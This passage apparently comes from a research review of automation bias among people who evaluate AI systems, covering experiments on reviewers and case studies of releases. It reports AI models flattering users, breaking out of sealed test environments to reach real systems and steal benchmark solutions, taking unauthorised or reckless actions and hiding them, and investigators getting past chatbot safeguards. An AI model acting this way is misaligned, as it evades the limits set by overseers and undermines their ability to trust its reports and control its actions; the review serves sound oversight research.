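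The most recent evidence comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Yet 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse.

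People who worry this often about relying on a tool have some awareness of its limits, but they may lack the time to act on the worry. AI has also increased the amount of code waiting for review, and 47% of respondents said they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often than before, while 19% said they did so less often. An evaluator with a queue of models to approve could similarly know what a suite leaves out but not have time to test it.

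In the same survey, 71% said they now concentrated more on matters such as a change's design and purpose, which points away from automation bias. If AI deals with the small mistakes and people spend the time saved on questions it handles badly, relying on it broadens the review. However, Newman and colleagues recorded what developers said about their reviews, not what those reviews found. Opinions about a tool can also differ from its effects. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at a Swedish company mostly preferred to have the AI's review up front, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The assisted developers in Tufano's study also had the AI's review up front, but gained little from it.

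### What security scanners leave to the tester

A security scanner resembles an AI test suite more closely than a general code reviewer does, because it looks for known types of weakness. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 programs that search source code for security flaws. The programs repeatedly target well-known problems such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form, but cover insecure design, bad configuration and risks from other people's software much less. More than half of the papers describing these tools do not systematically report the tools' limitations, so a tester may struggle to find out what a scanner leaves out. Because the survey covers the tools and not the people who use them, it shows that there is room for omission errors but not how often testers make them.

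What reviewers find also depends on what they think they are looking for. In an experiment described in *Less is More* (2022), developers told to look for security problems had eight times the odds of finding a vulnerability as those who weren't. One of the planted flaws was the use of MD5, a broken method of protecting passwords, and 79% of the uninstructed group missed it. Some said they had been focusing on something else, such as the code's readability.

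The experiment varied the instructions, not the software, but reviewers may also treat a scan report as an instruction to deal with the problems it lists. The 79% of developers who missed the flaw had no scan results to mislead them, so reviewers who miss a flaw that a tool didn't flag might have missed it without the tool too.

### Court files and a fixed checklist

People checking court files did better with an AI assistant. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, recruited 66 law students to review debt-collection cases. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, a California court can rule for the company claiming the debt only after checking that the paperwork meets certain requirements. The students had up to ten minutes per file to mark whether each of seven requirements was satisfied. Some of them had an AI assistant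 that gave a recommendation on every requirement, with quotations from the documents. These students were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without it.

The study does not report separately on defects the assistant missed, which would directly test for omission errors. The closest evidence is how many defects students caught under each requirement. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. No file had a defect under the seventh requirement.

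| Requirement | Defects | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and lawsuit filed in time | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
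| Total | 105 | 81 | 87 |

Students caught six more defects overall with the assistant, but all of the gain came from one requirement, comparing the amounts in two documents. On the other requirements, students with the assistant caught 69 of 86 defects and students without it caught 70. Students with the assistant caught slightly fewer defects in addresses and balances. A difference of one or two cases could easily be chance, so these figures neither establish nor rule out omission errors.

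Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Each group made 1,519 decisions, so the improvement of 4.9 percentage points (5.6% in relative terms) amounts to about 74 fewer errors. Only six of those were missed defects, and the rest were valid items wrongly rejected. Fewer false alarms are valuable to a court, but for someone deciding whether to release a chatbot, a missed failure is usually the greater risk. The main result for that decision is that the students worked a quarter faster without clearly missing more defects.

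The students must also have corrected some of the assistant's mistakes. On the payment-date requirement, students alone were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 86%, and students with the assistant 88%. Worledge and colleagues caution that people might come to rely on it too much over weeks or months, which a four-hour study could not detect.

### Closed checklists and open searches

The law students had a closed task of answering seven questions. The assistant addressed all seven, so a student who accepted all of its answers had at least considered everything that counted. Tufano's developers had an open task, because a program can be wrong in any number of ways. GPT-4's review covered fewer than half of the planted faults, so a developer who accepted all of its comments still had most of the faults left to consider.

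A checklist alone does not explain the difference, because the students in Berlin also had a closed task and still missed more of the errors the software had not flagged. Every item in a specification needed one of two labels, and the software examined all of them. But the students could pass over an unflagged item without recording anything, and the software explained only its warnings. The law students had to enter a decision on every requirement, and even when the assistant wrongly marked one as satisfied, it quoted evidence they could compare with the file. Requiring people to record a decision on each item a tool has passed, and showing them the evidence, may matter more than giving them a complete list.

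Other differences could also explain the results. The court assistant was right 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while GPT-4 found less than half of the planted faults. The law students had also just received 80 minutes of training in what to look for. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving two groups of developers the same code and the same GPT-4 review, and asking only one group to sign off on each type of fault.

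An evaluator's work includes both kinds of task. Checking whether a judge labelled the saved replies correctly is a closed task, and an evaluator who had to confirm each label beside its reply would be in much the same position as the law students. But nobody does that with thousands of replies. An evaluator who opens only the replies in Garak's hit log is closer to the students in Berlin, who could skip anything that wasn't flagged.

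Looking for other ways the bank's chatbot could go wrong is open-ended and takes more effort than reviewing code. A developer can read the whole program, including the lines the tool did not flag, but an evaluator has nothing to read in Spanish until someone writes a Spanish prompt. Evaluators may therefore leave more unexamined than the developers in Tufano's study did. But an evaluator who knows that the suite sends only English prompts has a better idea of where to look than a developer facing several hundred unflagged lines.

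## What has been measured in people who evaluate AI systems?

No published experiment appears to have given AI safety evaluators a test suite's results and recorded what they examined next. In the closest experiment, students tested a chatbot with and without AI help. In others, people did research to check a model's answers, or labeled text after seeing an AI's labels. Interviews with professional red-teamers suggest further reasons why a failure might go unexamined, but they don't measure how often that happens.

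### Students testing a shopping chatbot

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students at an American university look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half started with the AI help. One program suggested attacks, a second judged each finished conversation, naming any failure in it, and a third drafted a report for the student to edit. Most of the students had never red-teamed before.

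| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 248 | 310 |
| Attacks recorded as successful | 11 (4%) | 51 (16%) |
| Attack strategies tried per student (average) | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per student (average) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure covered per student (average) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Replies rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Length of report (median) | 16 words | 52 words |

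With AI help, 38 of the 71 students tried more strategies and only seven tried fewer, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. But the AI program drew its suggestions from a fixed list of 12 strategies, and the researchers used the same list to measure variety. Between them, students working alone had already tried every strategy on the list, so the program mainly spread known attacks to more people. Six students said its suggestions had limited their own ideas.

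A program that suggests what to try next also differs from a suite that reports no problems. The judge is more like such a suite, but it flagged 275 of the 310 replies. The 35 unflagged replies are too few to show much about how people treat a pass.

The students seem to have accepted most of what the judge wrote. The type of failure they recorded matched the judge's label on 264 of the 275 flagged replies, and they submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when working with AI.

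This is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because the students recorded only 51 attacks as successful, so on at least 224 of the flagged replies they did not think their attack had worked. They may have disagreed with the judge's label but left it in place, or counted an attack as successful only when it produced the failure they wanted.

Nobody independently checked the replies, so the rise in successful attacks could reflect better attacks or a looser standard for calling a reply a failure. Even the prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the session with AI help (13% against 4%). The students may have learned from the suggestions, or the judge may have made them more willing to call a reply a failure.

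Park and colleagues then showed the results to four professionals who evaluate AI for online shopping. These evaluators questioned the tools, asking when the attack strategies were last updated and whether they could rerun a successful attack after a fix. One worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages". However, they were thinking aloud in front of researchers and had no release pending, so they may have been more careful than usual.

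### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

People can also trust a model's mistakes more after checking its work. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

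Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their final answers were right about 74% of the time. They would have scored 75% by copying GPT-4 throughout, which would also have saved about 16 hours of research.

A participant can reasonably become more confident in a single wrong answer. Suppose the participant thinks GPT-4 has a 75% chance of being right, and that research exposes half of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A participant who finds no error should raise the estimate to 86%, and one who finds an error should lower it to zero. Since each outcome occurs for half of the wrong answers, average confidence in wrong answers should drop from 75% to 43%.

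In the experiment it rose, so participants probably missed contradictions or gave too much weight to weak support. Many said they accepted GPT-4's answer because they had found nothing against it. An evaluator who tries a few Spanish prompts after a clean pass and sees no failure could make the same mistake. But the finding is based on only 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading material online could have heavily influenced it.

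Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. These did not improve accuracy overall (73% with them, 74% without). In the first of two waves, participants with the questions did slightly but significantly worse, and in the second there was no significant difference. Experts later reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged that only 39% would help a non-expert find the truth, so the result is better evidence about these questions than about structured guidance in general.

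In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people could talk to GPT-3.5 before answering difficult questions. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone scored 75%. People who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

### A reanalysis of an encouraging result

These findings seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. The study was about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, which suggested that ordinary conversation could expose its mistakes.

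Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the answers, all to factual questions. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers to a four-choice test, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone would score 55% with guessing, and the model would score 70%. Together they would score

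$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.82$$

or 82%, although the person accepted every mistake the model made on unfamiliar questions.

The number of messages does not prove that this happened, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. On another task, answering questions about long stories, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy. But the reanalysis shows that a good combined score is poor evidence of careful checking.

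Recchia's participants deferred to the model they were evaluating, whereas safety evaluators with automation bias would defer to a separate testing tool. The closest equivalent in safety work is an evaluator who believes a model's account of its own behaviour, as nearly happened in the Fable 5.2 experiment. Safety evaluators also tend to know more about AI failures than Recchia's freelancers knew about surgery. Every participant in Recchia's main experiment saw GPT-4's answer before researching, so there was no comparison group to show whether seeing it made the research worse.

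### Labelling after seeing an AI's label

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared people who labelled text unaided with people who first saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. The researchers recruited 410 people online to label quotations from community discussions, mainly about COVID vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quotation by theme, and the researchers kept any label that at least three of them chose.

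People working unaided on the New York quotations agreed with about 40% of GPT-4's labels. Those who saw GPT-4's labels first agreed with between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions also changed what people found in the data. People who saw suggestions found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 19 of the 200 quotations, compared with four for people working unaided.

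People who saw suggested labels were no faster than those who didn't, so they don't seem to have accepted the labels to save time. They also reported more confidence in their answers. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how many they accepted. The effect may therefore be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, rather than special trust in machines.

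The changed labels are not necessarily less accurate. Choosing a theme is subjective, and the annotators often disagreed with one another even without help. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been better than the labels people would have chosen alone. Similarly, when an evaluator is deciding whether a reply is harmful, seeing a judge's label could help them notice a useful point or lead them to drop a sound objection.

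The effect is more clearly a problem when people are supposed to be checking the AI. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from people working unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A developer who checks an AI judge by asking people to review its verdicts could overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

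Not all researchers who build AI benchmarks guard against automation bias. For *Risky-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, two students saw each of the automated judge's verdicts and either confirmed or corrected it. They corrected fewer than 5%. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, the human checkers could not see the automated judge's verdicts and disagreed with 31 of 450 (7%).

Other studies in which people worked independently found more disagreement with automated verdicts. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled 105 replies without AI assistance, and 33 of those labels (31%) differed from the automated ones. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a study of release testing, two people judged 60 test cases with the automated verdicts hidden to control automation bias. One disagreed with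 an AI judge on 20% of the cases and the other on 27%, and they disagreed with each other on 17%.

People disagreed least in the study that showed them the verdicts, as automation bias would predict, but the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison. *LongDS-Bench* gave its checkers the correct answers, which made disagreement less likely, while the person in the study of system prompts had to sort replies into several categories. The judge in *Risky-Bench* may also have been very accurate, since a second AI model disagreed with it on only 3.4% of the cases it reviewed.

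Someone who reviewed only the flagged answers in *LongDS-Bench* would miss most of the judge's errors. People checked 225 answers the judge had passed and found 22 wrong, and they checked 225 it had failed and found nine right. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found similar leniency in tests of search engines, where an AI model often rated passages as more relevant than human assessors did.

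In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, search engine specialists Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call careless approval of an AI's labels the "rubber-stamp effect". They cite several experiments in which people conformed to an AI's judgement even when it was demonstrably wrong. They suggest measuring the effect by having people label the same items with and without the AI's labels. A safety team could do this with a few hundred saved replies, randomly hiding the AI's verdict from half of its reviewers.

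### Earlier studies of people and testing tools

Some of the older research looked at tools that explain models rather than test them. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used interpretability tools, which produce charts of how a model reaches its predictions. They observed 11 people at work and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An evaluator who misunderstands what Garak's "840/840" means has a similar problem, and reading the transcripts more carefully would only partly solve it.

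AdaTest++, a tool from 2023, let a person direct a language model as it suggested tests for another model. In a small user study, people found failures across a wide range of topics, including some that earlier audits had rarely reported. This is another sign that automated suggestions can broaden a search, but the study did not show what the same people would have found without the tool.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites research by Deng and colleagues in which professionals struggled to apply general-purpose fairness toolkits to their own projects. These toolkits check whether a model treats groups of people differently. People who notice that a tool fits badly may trust it less. The danger of overreliance is greater when a general-purpose suite runs smoothly and nobody notices the poor fit.

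### How red-teamers work

Ren and colleagues also interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work. Of the 15 red-teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. They complained that the tools were inaccurate or did not meet their needs. This looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, though the tools have since improved.

Testers who avoided automation could still search narrowly. At one social media company, a team of four split up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another interviewee tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. An experiment comparing these testers with people using an automated suite might show no difference, because both groups would be working from a list.

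One manager discouraged attacks that people had already described online, reasoning that the engineers would have fixed them. An evaluator makes the same assumption when they treat a clean pass as proof that someone has dealt with a problem. However, the manager was trusting colleagues, not a result reported by software.

Testers often had little time or power to act on what they found. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Apollo Research has complained about receiving final models shortly before launch, which suggests that outside evaluators are also short of time. On one project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers who were defending. On the fifth day, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. On another project, testers paused the sensors used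 by a weather-prediction system, and managers eventually ordered them to stop their attacks.

In cases like these, people found the failure, but the organisation did not want to hear about it. A researcher who counted only the failures in the final report could wrongly conclude that the evaluators had been inattentive. Researchers could also misread how evaluators handle disturbing material. Interviewees described the strain of reading violent or sexual content, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. An evaluator might leave such replies to an automated judge to avoid reading them, even with little faith in its verdicts.

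The number of transcripts is another reason for evaluators not to read them all. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes Docent and Inspect Scout, software tools that search transcripts for signs of trouble. Researchers have used Docent to find unsolvable problems in some benchmarks, which the scores alone would not have revealed. Such tools could help evaluators find failures that a judge missed, but evaluators could also accept this second automated result without checking it.

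Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that too much automation could gradually weaken red-teamers' skills and their control over their work. They point to the history of social media content moderation, where moderators built up expertise by handling difficult cases. The comparison is plausible, but the article offers no measurements of red-teamers' skills before and after automation.

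AI companies say they test their systems with both people and software. According to Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025), automated red-teaming complements human testing and has shortened the time between finding a problem and fixing it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how human testers' findings become automated tests. When people testing the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its safeguards, including ones that let through sexually explicit images, OpenAI used some of their prompts to build automated evaluations.

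If suites grow in this way, automation bias could harm more than a single release. Evaluators who explore less after a clean pass would find fewer new failures, so the next version of the suite would have fewer new tests. The suite might keep passing models while its coverage fell further behind the ways people use those models.

Outsiders can struggle to tell how freely human testers explored. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) collected 228 works on red-teaming, 190 on automated methods and 38 on manual ones. Some reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the testers' instructions. Those instructions could matter a great deal, since code reviewers found a security flaw much more often when told to look for one.

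### The missing experiment

In a direct test, researchers would give a chatbot several faults that the test suite doesn't cover, such as a willingness to write phishing emails in Spanish or after the twentieth message. They would then ask working evaluators to list the chatbot's failures and recommend whether to release it, randomly assigning some to receive the suite's results and others to work without them. The main outcome would be how many of the planted faults each group found.

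The chatbot should have two versions that share the same faults outside the suite's coverage. The first would have no other faults, so it would pass every test. The second would also have faults that the suite catches. If people using the suite missed more of the shared faults than people working without it, but only in the first version, the clean pass probably reassured them. If this happened only in the second version, the flagged failures may have taken up their attention, as GPT-4's minor comments may have done in Tufano's code-review experiment.

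Evaluators without the suite would have less time for Spanish attacks because they would have to test ordinary English ones by hand. The suite could therefore make its users less curious and still leave them with as many discoveries as the other group. A third group would help separate these effects. Its members would see the suite's list of tests and learn that another team was handling them, but would not see any results. They would have as much time to explore as the suite's users, without the reassurance of a passing result.

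Evaluators should be free to finish early, because stopping too soon is one of the errors being studied. The software should record every prompt they send and every transcript they open, since even professional pilots misremembered what they had seen. Experts who don't know which group an evaluator was in should decide whether each reported failure is real. That would avoid the main uncertainty in the study by Park and colleagues, where the students judged whether their own attacks had worked.

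Researchers should also ask evaluators how likely they think it is that a failure remains, and where. The answers would help distinguish evaluators who knew Spanish was untested and decided to stop from those who never thought of it. Researchers could separately test whether evaluators check the judge's work by including a few replies with deliberately wrong labels, a method Dietz and colleagues recommend for testing annotators' vigilance.

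Finding enough evaluators may be the hardest part. If people without the suite find a share $p_1$ of the outside faults and people with it find $p_2$, the number of independent observations needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If the suite reduced fault detection from 40% to 20%, a study would need about 78 observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each evaluator on four faults would produce these observations quickly, but a person who finds one fault is more likely to find another. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, each group would need 1.6 times as many observations, or about 125 from 32 evaluators.

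Detecting a smaller effect would take many more evaluators. If the detection rate fell from 37.4% to 30.1%, as it did for unmarked cancers in one of the mammogram studies, the same calculation gives 262 evaluators per group. Few organisations employ that many, so several developers and outside institutes would probably have to pool their staff. They could need fewer evaluators if each one tested two different chatbots, one with the suite and one without, so that people were compared with themselves.

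A developer could collect similar data during ordinary work. For a random half of its releases, it could withhold the suite's results until evaluators had finished their own search, then compare how many failures outside the suite's coverage evaluators found in each half. The developer would not know how many such failures existed, but random assignment would make the two halves comparable over enough releases. Evaluators would also face real deadlines and waiting product teams, which are difficult to reproduce in a laboratory.

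## Which serious failures came after good test results, and was over-reliance the cause?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered people. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users, although some of OpenAI's testers had felt something was wrong. This is probably the best-documented case of an AI developer giving good scores more weight than a human warning.

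Such cases involve working evaluators deciding on real releases, unlike the experiments on students and auditors. But a case has no comparison group, so it rarely proves what people would have done without the good scores. Only a few episodes have a record of both the good result and the later failure. The others here are two from Anthropic's work in 2026 and, less clearly, a US government watchdog's covert test of four chatbots.

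### The update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised users too readily, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

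OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several ways the company checked the update before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on stored questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
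| Hands-on testing by experts on the staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The automated tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because no test in the release process tracked it. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

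The testers gave OpenAI a second chance to catch the problem. The company had to decide whether their subjective impression was reason enough to hold back an update with good results, and it released the update because users in the trial had responded well. OpenAI now says this "was the wrong call".

### Why the users' approval was weak evidence

For the update, OpenAI began training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also tried the finished model on users and looked at the same kind of ratings, among other things. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery should do well on these ratings, so the trial could easily have given the same good result for a better model and for a more flattering one.

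Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem with its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. Once they have raised a concern, the chance of a serious problem is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 31\%$$

If users like bad updates as often as good ones, a successful trial leaves the figure at 31%. If they like bad updates only a quarter as often, a successful trial reduces it to 10%, and releasing the update starts to look reasonable. OpenAI acknowledges that its trials lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

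The testers' impression may also have been weak evidence. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but does not say how often testers had been uneasy about the others. If they had complained every time and nothing had gone wrong, giving their complaint less weight would have been sensible.

### Did OpenAI rely too much on the scores?

The failure could have been foreseen, since staff knew about sycophancy and testers noticed a change in the model. But the testers did not identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The people deciding on the release therefore had to weigh a vague warning against several clear numbers.

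Commercial pressure is harder to rule out. OpenAI does not mention any, but it wrote the main inside account of the decision, and admitting that it trusted metrics too much is less embarrassing than admitting that it rushed. A trial that measures whether people like a product is also partly a commercial test, so a manager who cared only about growth would have released the update, as would one who cared about users' welfare but trusted the trial.

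The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers' judgment. That is close to a commission error, but not a perfect fit, because OpenAI's experts did search by hand, and the decisive result came from users, whose reactions the software only added up. The company may have preferred numbers to impressions, whether or not a machine produced the numbers.

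OpenAI's procedures probably encouraged that preference, because safety tests could block a release but concerns about a model's general behaviour were not formal grounds for blocking one. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over such concerns, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good.

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between releasing the update and withholding it. The company could also have spent another day asking the testers to work out what felt wrong, perhaps by talking to the model about personal problems. Automation bias is supposed to discourage this kind of search, and the good scores did the same if they made the extra day seem unnecessary. But OpenAI does not say whether anyone suggested more testing.

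### Intrusions in old test transcripts

A benchmark score can also hide a failure that is plain in the transcripts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment for testing their hacking skills. According to Willison (2026), one had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's solutions. A harness that checks only final answers would mark stolen solutions as correct, so such an intrusion could raise a model's score.

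The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for signs that models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, and the earliest dated from April, three months before.

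Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a setup mistake in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. Customers would not have used the models in this state, so the incidents are better evidence about how Anthropic ran its tests than about the released products.

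Anthropic's evaluators would have been unlikely to find the six runs by reading more transcripts at random instead of trusting the scores. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of opening one of them. For a 50% chance, they would have had to read about 15,400, which at ten minutes each is more than a year of full-time work.

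A targeted software search found the intrusions much more effectively than reading at random. They were found late mainly because nobody ran that search until another company's accident prompted it. Checking that a sealed environment is really sealed is a standard precaution, so the failure could have been anticipated. There was no test for it, and good benchmark scores may have made that gap less noticeable, but there is no evidence that anyone saw a warning and ignored it.

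### An incident the search missed

The search was incomplete. Anthropic announced the three incidents on July 30. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic eventually scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

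An automated search had found nothing beyond the three incidents, but it missed a fourth, in a January transcript outside the set it covered. This resembles a misleading clean pass, though for a collection of records rather than a model. Checking the search's results more carefully would not have revealed the fourth incident. An evaluator would have had to ask which runs the search had not covered.

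Anthropic says it relied on a search by an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Speed therefore explains the gap at least as well as misplaced trust does. In its July announcement, Anthropic also said that the details reflected its current understanding and might change, which people don't usually say when they believe a search is complete.

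The fourth incident came to light during an ordinary task with a different purpose. Handing over a full set of records requires knowing where all the records are, unlike reading the results of a search. The bank's evaluator might similarly discover, while collecting files for an outside auditor, that a suite had skipped the chatbot's Spanish version.

The incidents seem to have made Anthropic less confident. In a later system card, a developer's report on a model's test results, Anthropic cites its "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures.

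### A one-day review before internal use

Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely as an agent inside the company. The review assessed alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview passed, and staff began using it on February 24, 2026. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that, during monitored internal use, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the US think tank IST.

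In these incidents, the model generally took reckless steps to complete a difficult task a user had set. In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done. Nearly all the severe incidents involved these earlier versions. Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved but did not think the reckless and deceptive behaviour had entirely disappeared.

The review covered the right subject but missed the failures, probably because a day was too short. Anthropic was most concerned about long tasks on networked computers, and such tasks are hard to reproduce in a test. An agent that misbehaves only after many hours of work on a real project has little chance to do so in a 24-hour review that also has to cover everything else.

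The short review could reflect commercial pressure, since a company in less of a hurry might have tested for a month. But the review was new, so the alternative may have been no review at that stage. Anthropic also kept monitoring the model after it passed, and that monitoring revealed the problems. Evaluators who treat a pass as permission for a cautious trial and keep watching the model are relying on the test sensibly.

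One detail in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview points the other way. The company says the model had seemed so reliable that staff came to use it broadly, often giving it more access and checking in with it less often than with earlier models. This resembles the fall in oversight that Ashraf found some years after companies automated their accounts. But staff may have relaxed because of their own good experience with the model, not because it had passed a review. A researcher would have to know how much freedom staff would have given the model without a review before blaming the review.

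### A good score that was never contradicted

Claude Mythos 5, a later model, looks like another case of failure after a good result. Anthropic reported that the model had achieved the best score yet on an outside company's benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests.

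The two results are compatible, because a model can be good at resisting other people's instructions and still overstep its own. The benchmark tested only that resistance, so the overstepping does not count as a failure of the benchmark. The Institute had also deliberately given the model internet access, again with its cyber safeguards switched off. An evaluator who took the prompt-injection score as general evidence of safety would have been mistaken, but nobody is on record as having done so.

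### Four chatbots that refused at first

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that each chatbot provided information that could help someone plan a serious attack. It took the investigators less than 12 hours per chatbot to get this information. Each chatbot's safeguards responded in some way, such as by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

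The good result in this case comes from the first stage of GAO's own tests. Brinsa (2026), the founder of an AI company, writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the report, that the investigators began with prompts prepared in advance from published sources, including academic studies. These prompts did not work on any of the four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the previous reply, and succeeded. A test suite that sent only the prepared prompts would have covered the right subject but stopped the attack too early, and it would have reported that all four chatbots passed.

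The companies' own suites may have used longer attacks, so the case does not show what their evaluators had seen before release. GAO also ran only one test on each chatbot and did not reveal which chatbot received which scenario, so readers cannot use its results to rank the companies or estimate how often an attempt like this would succeed.

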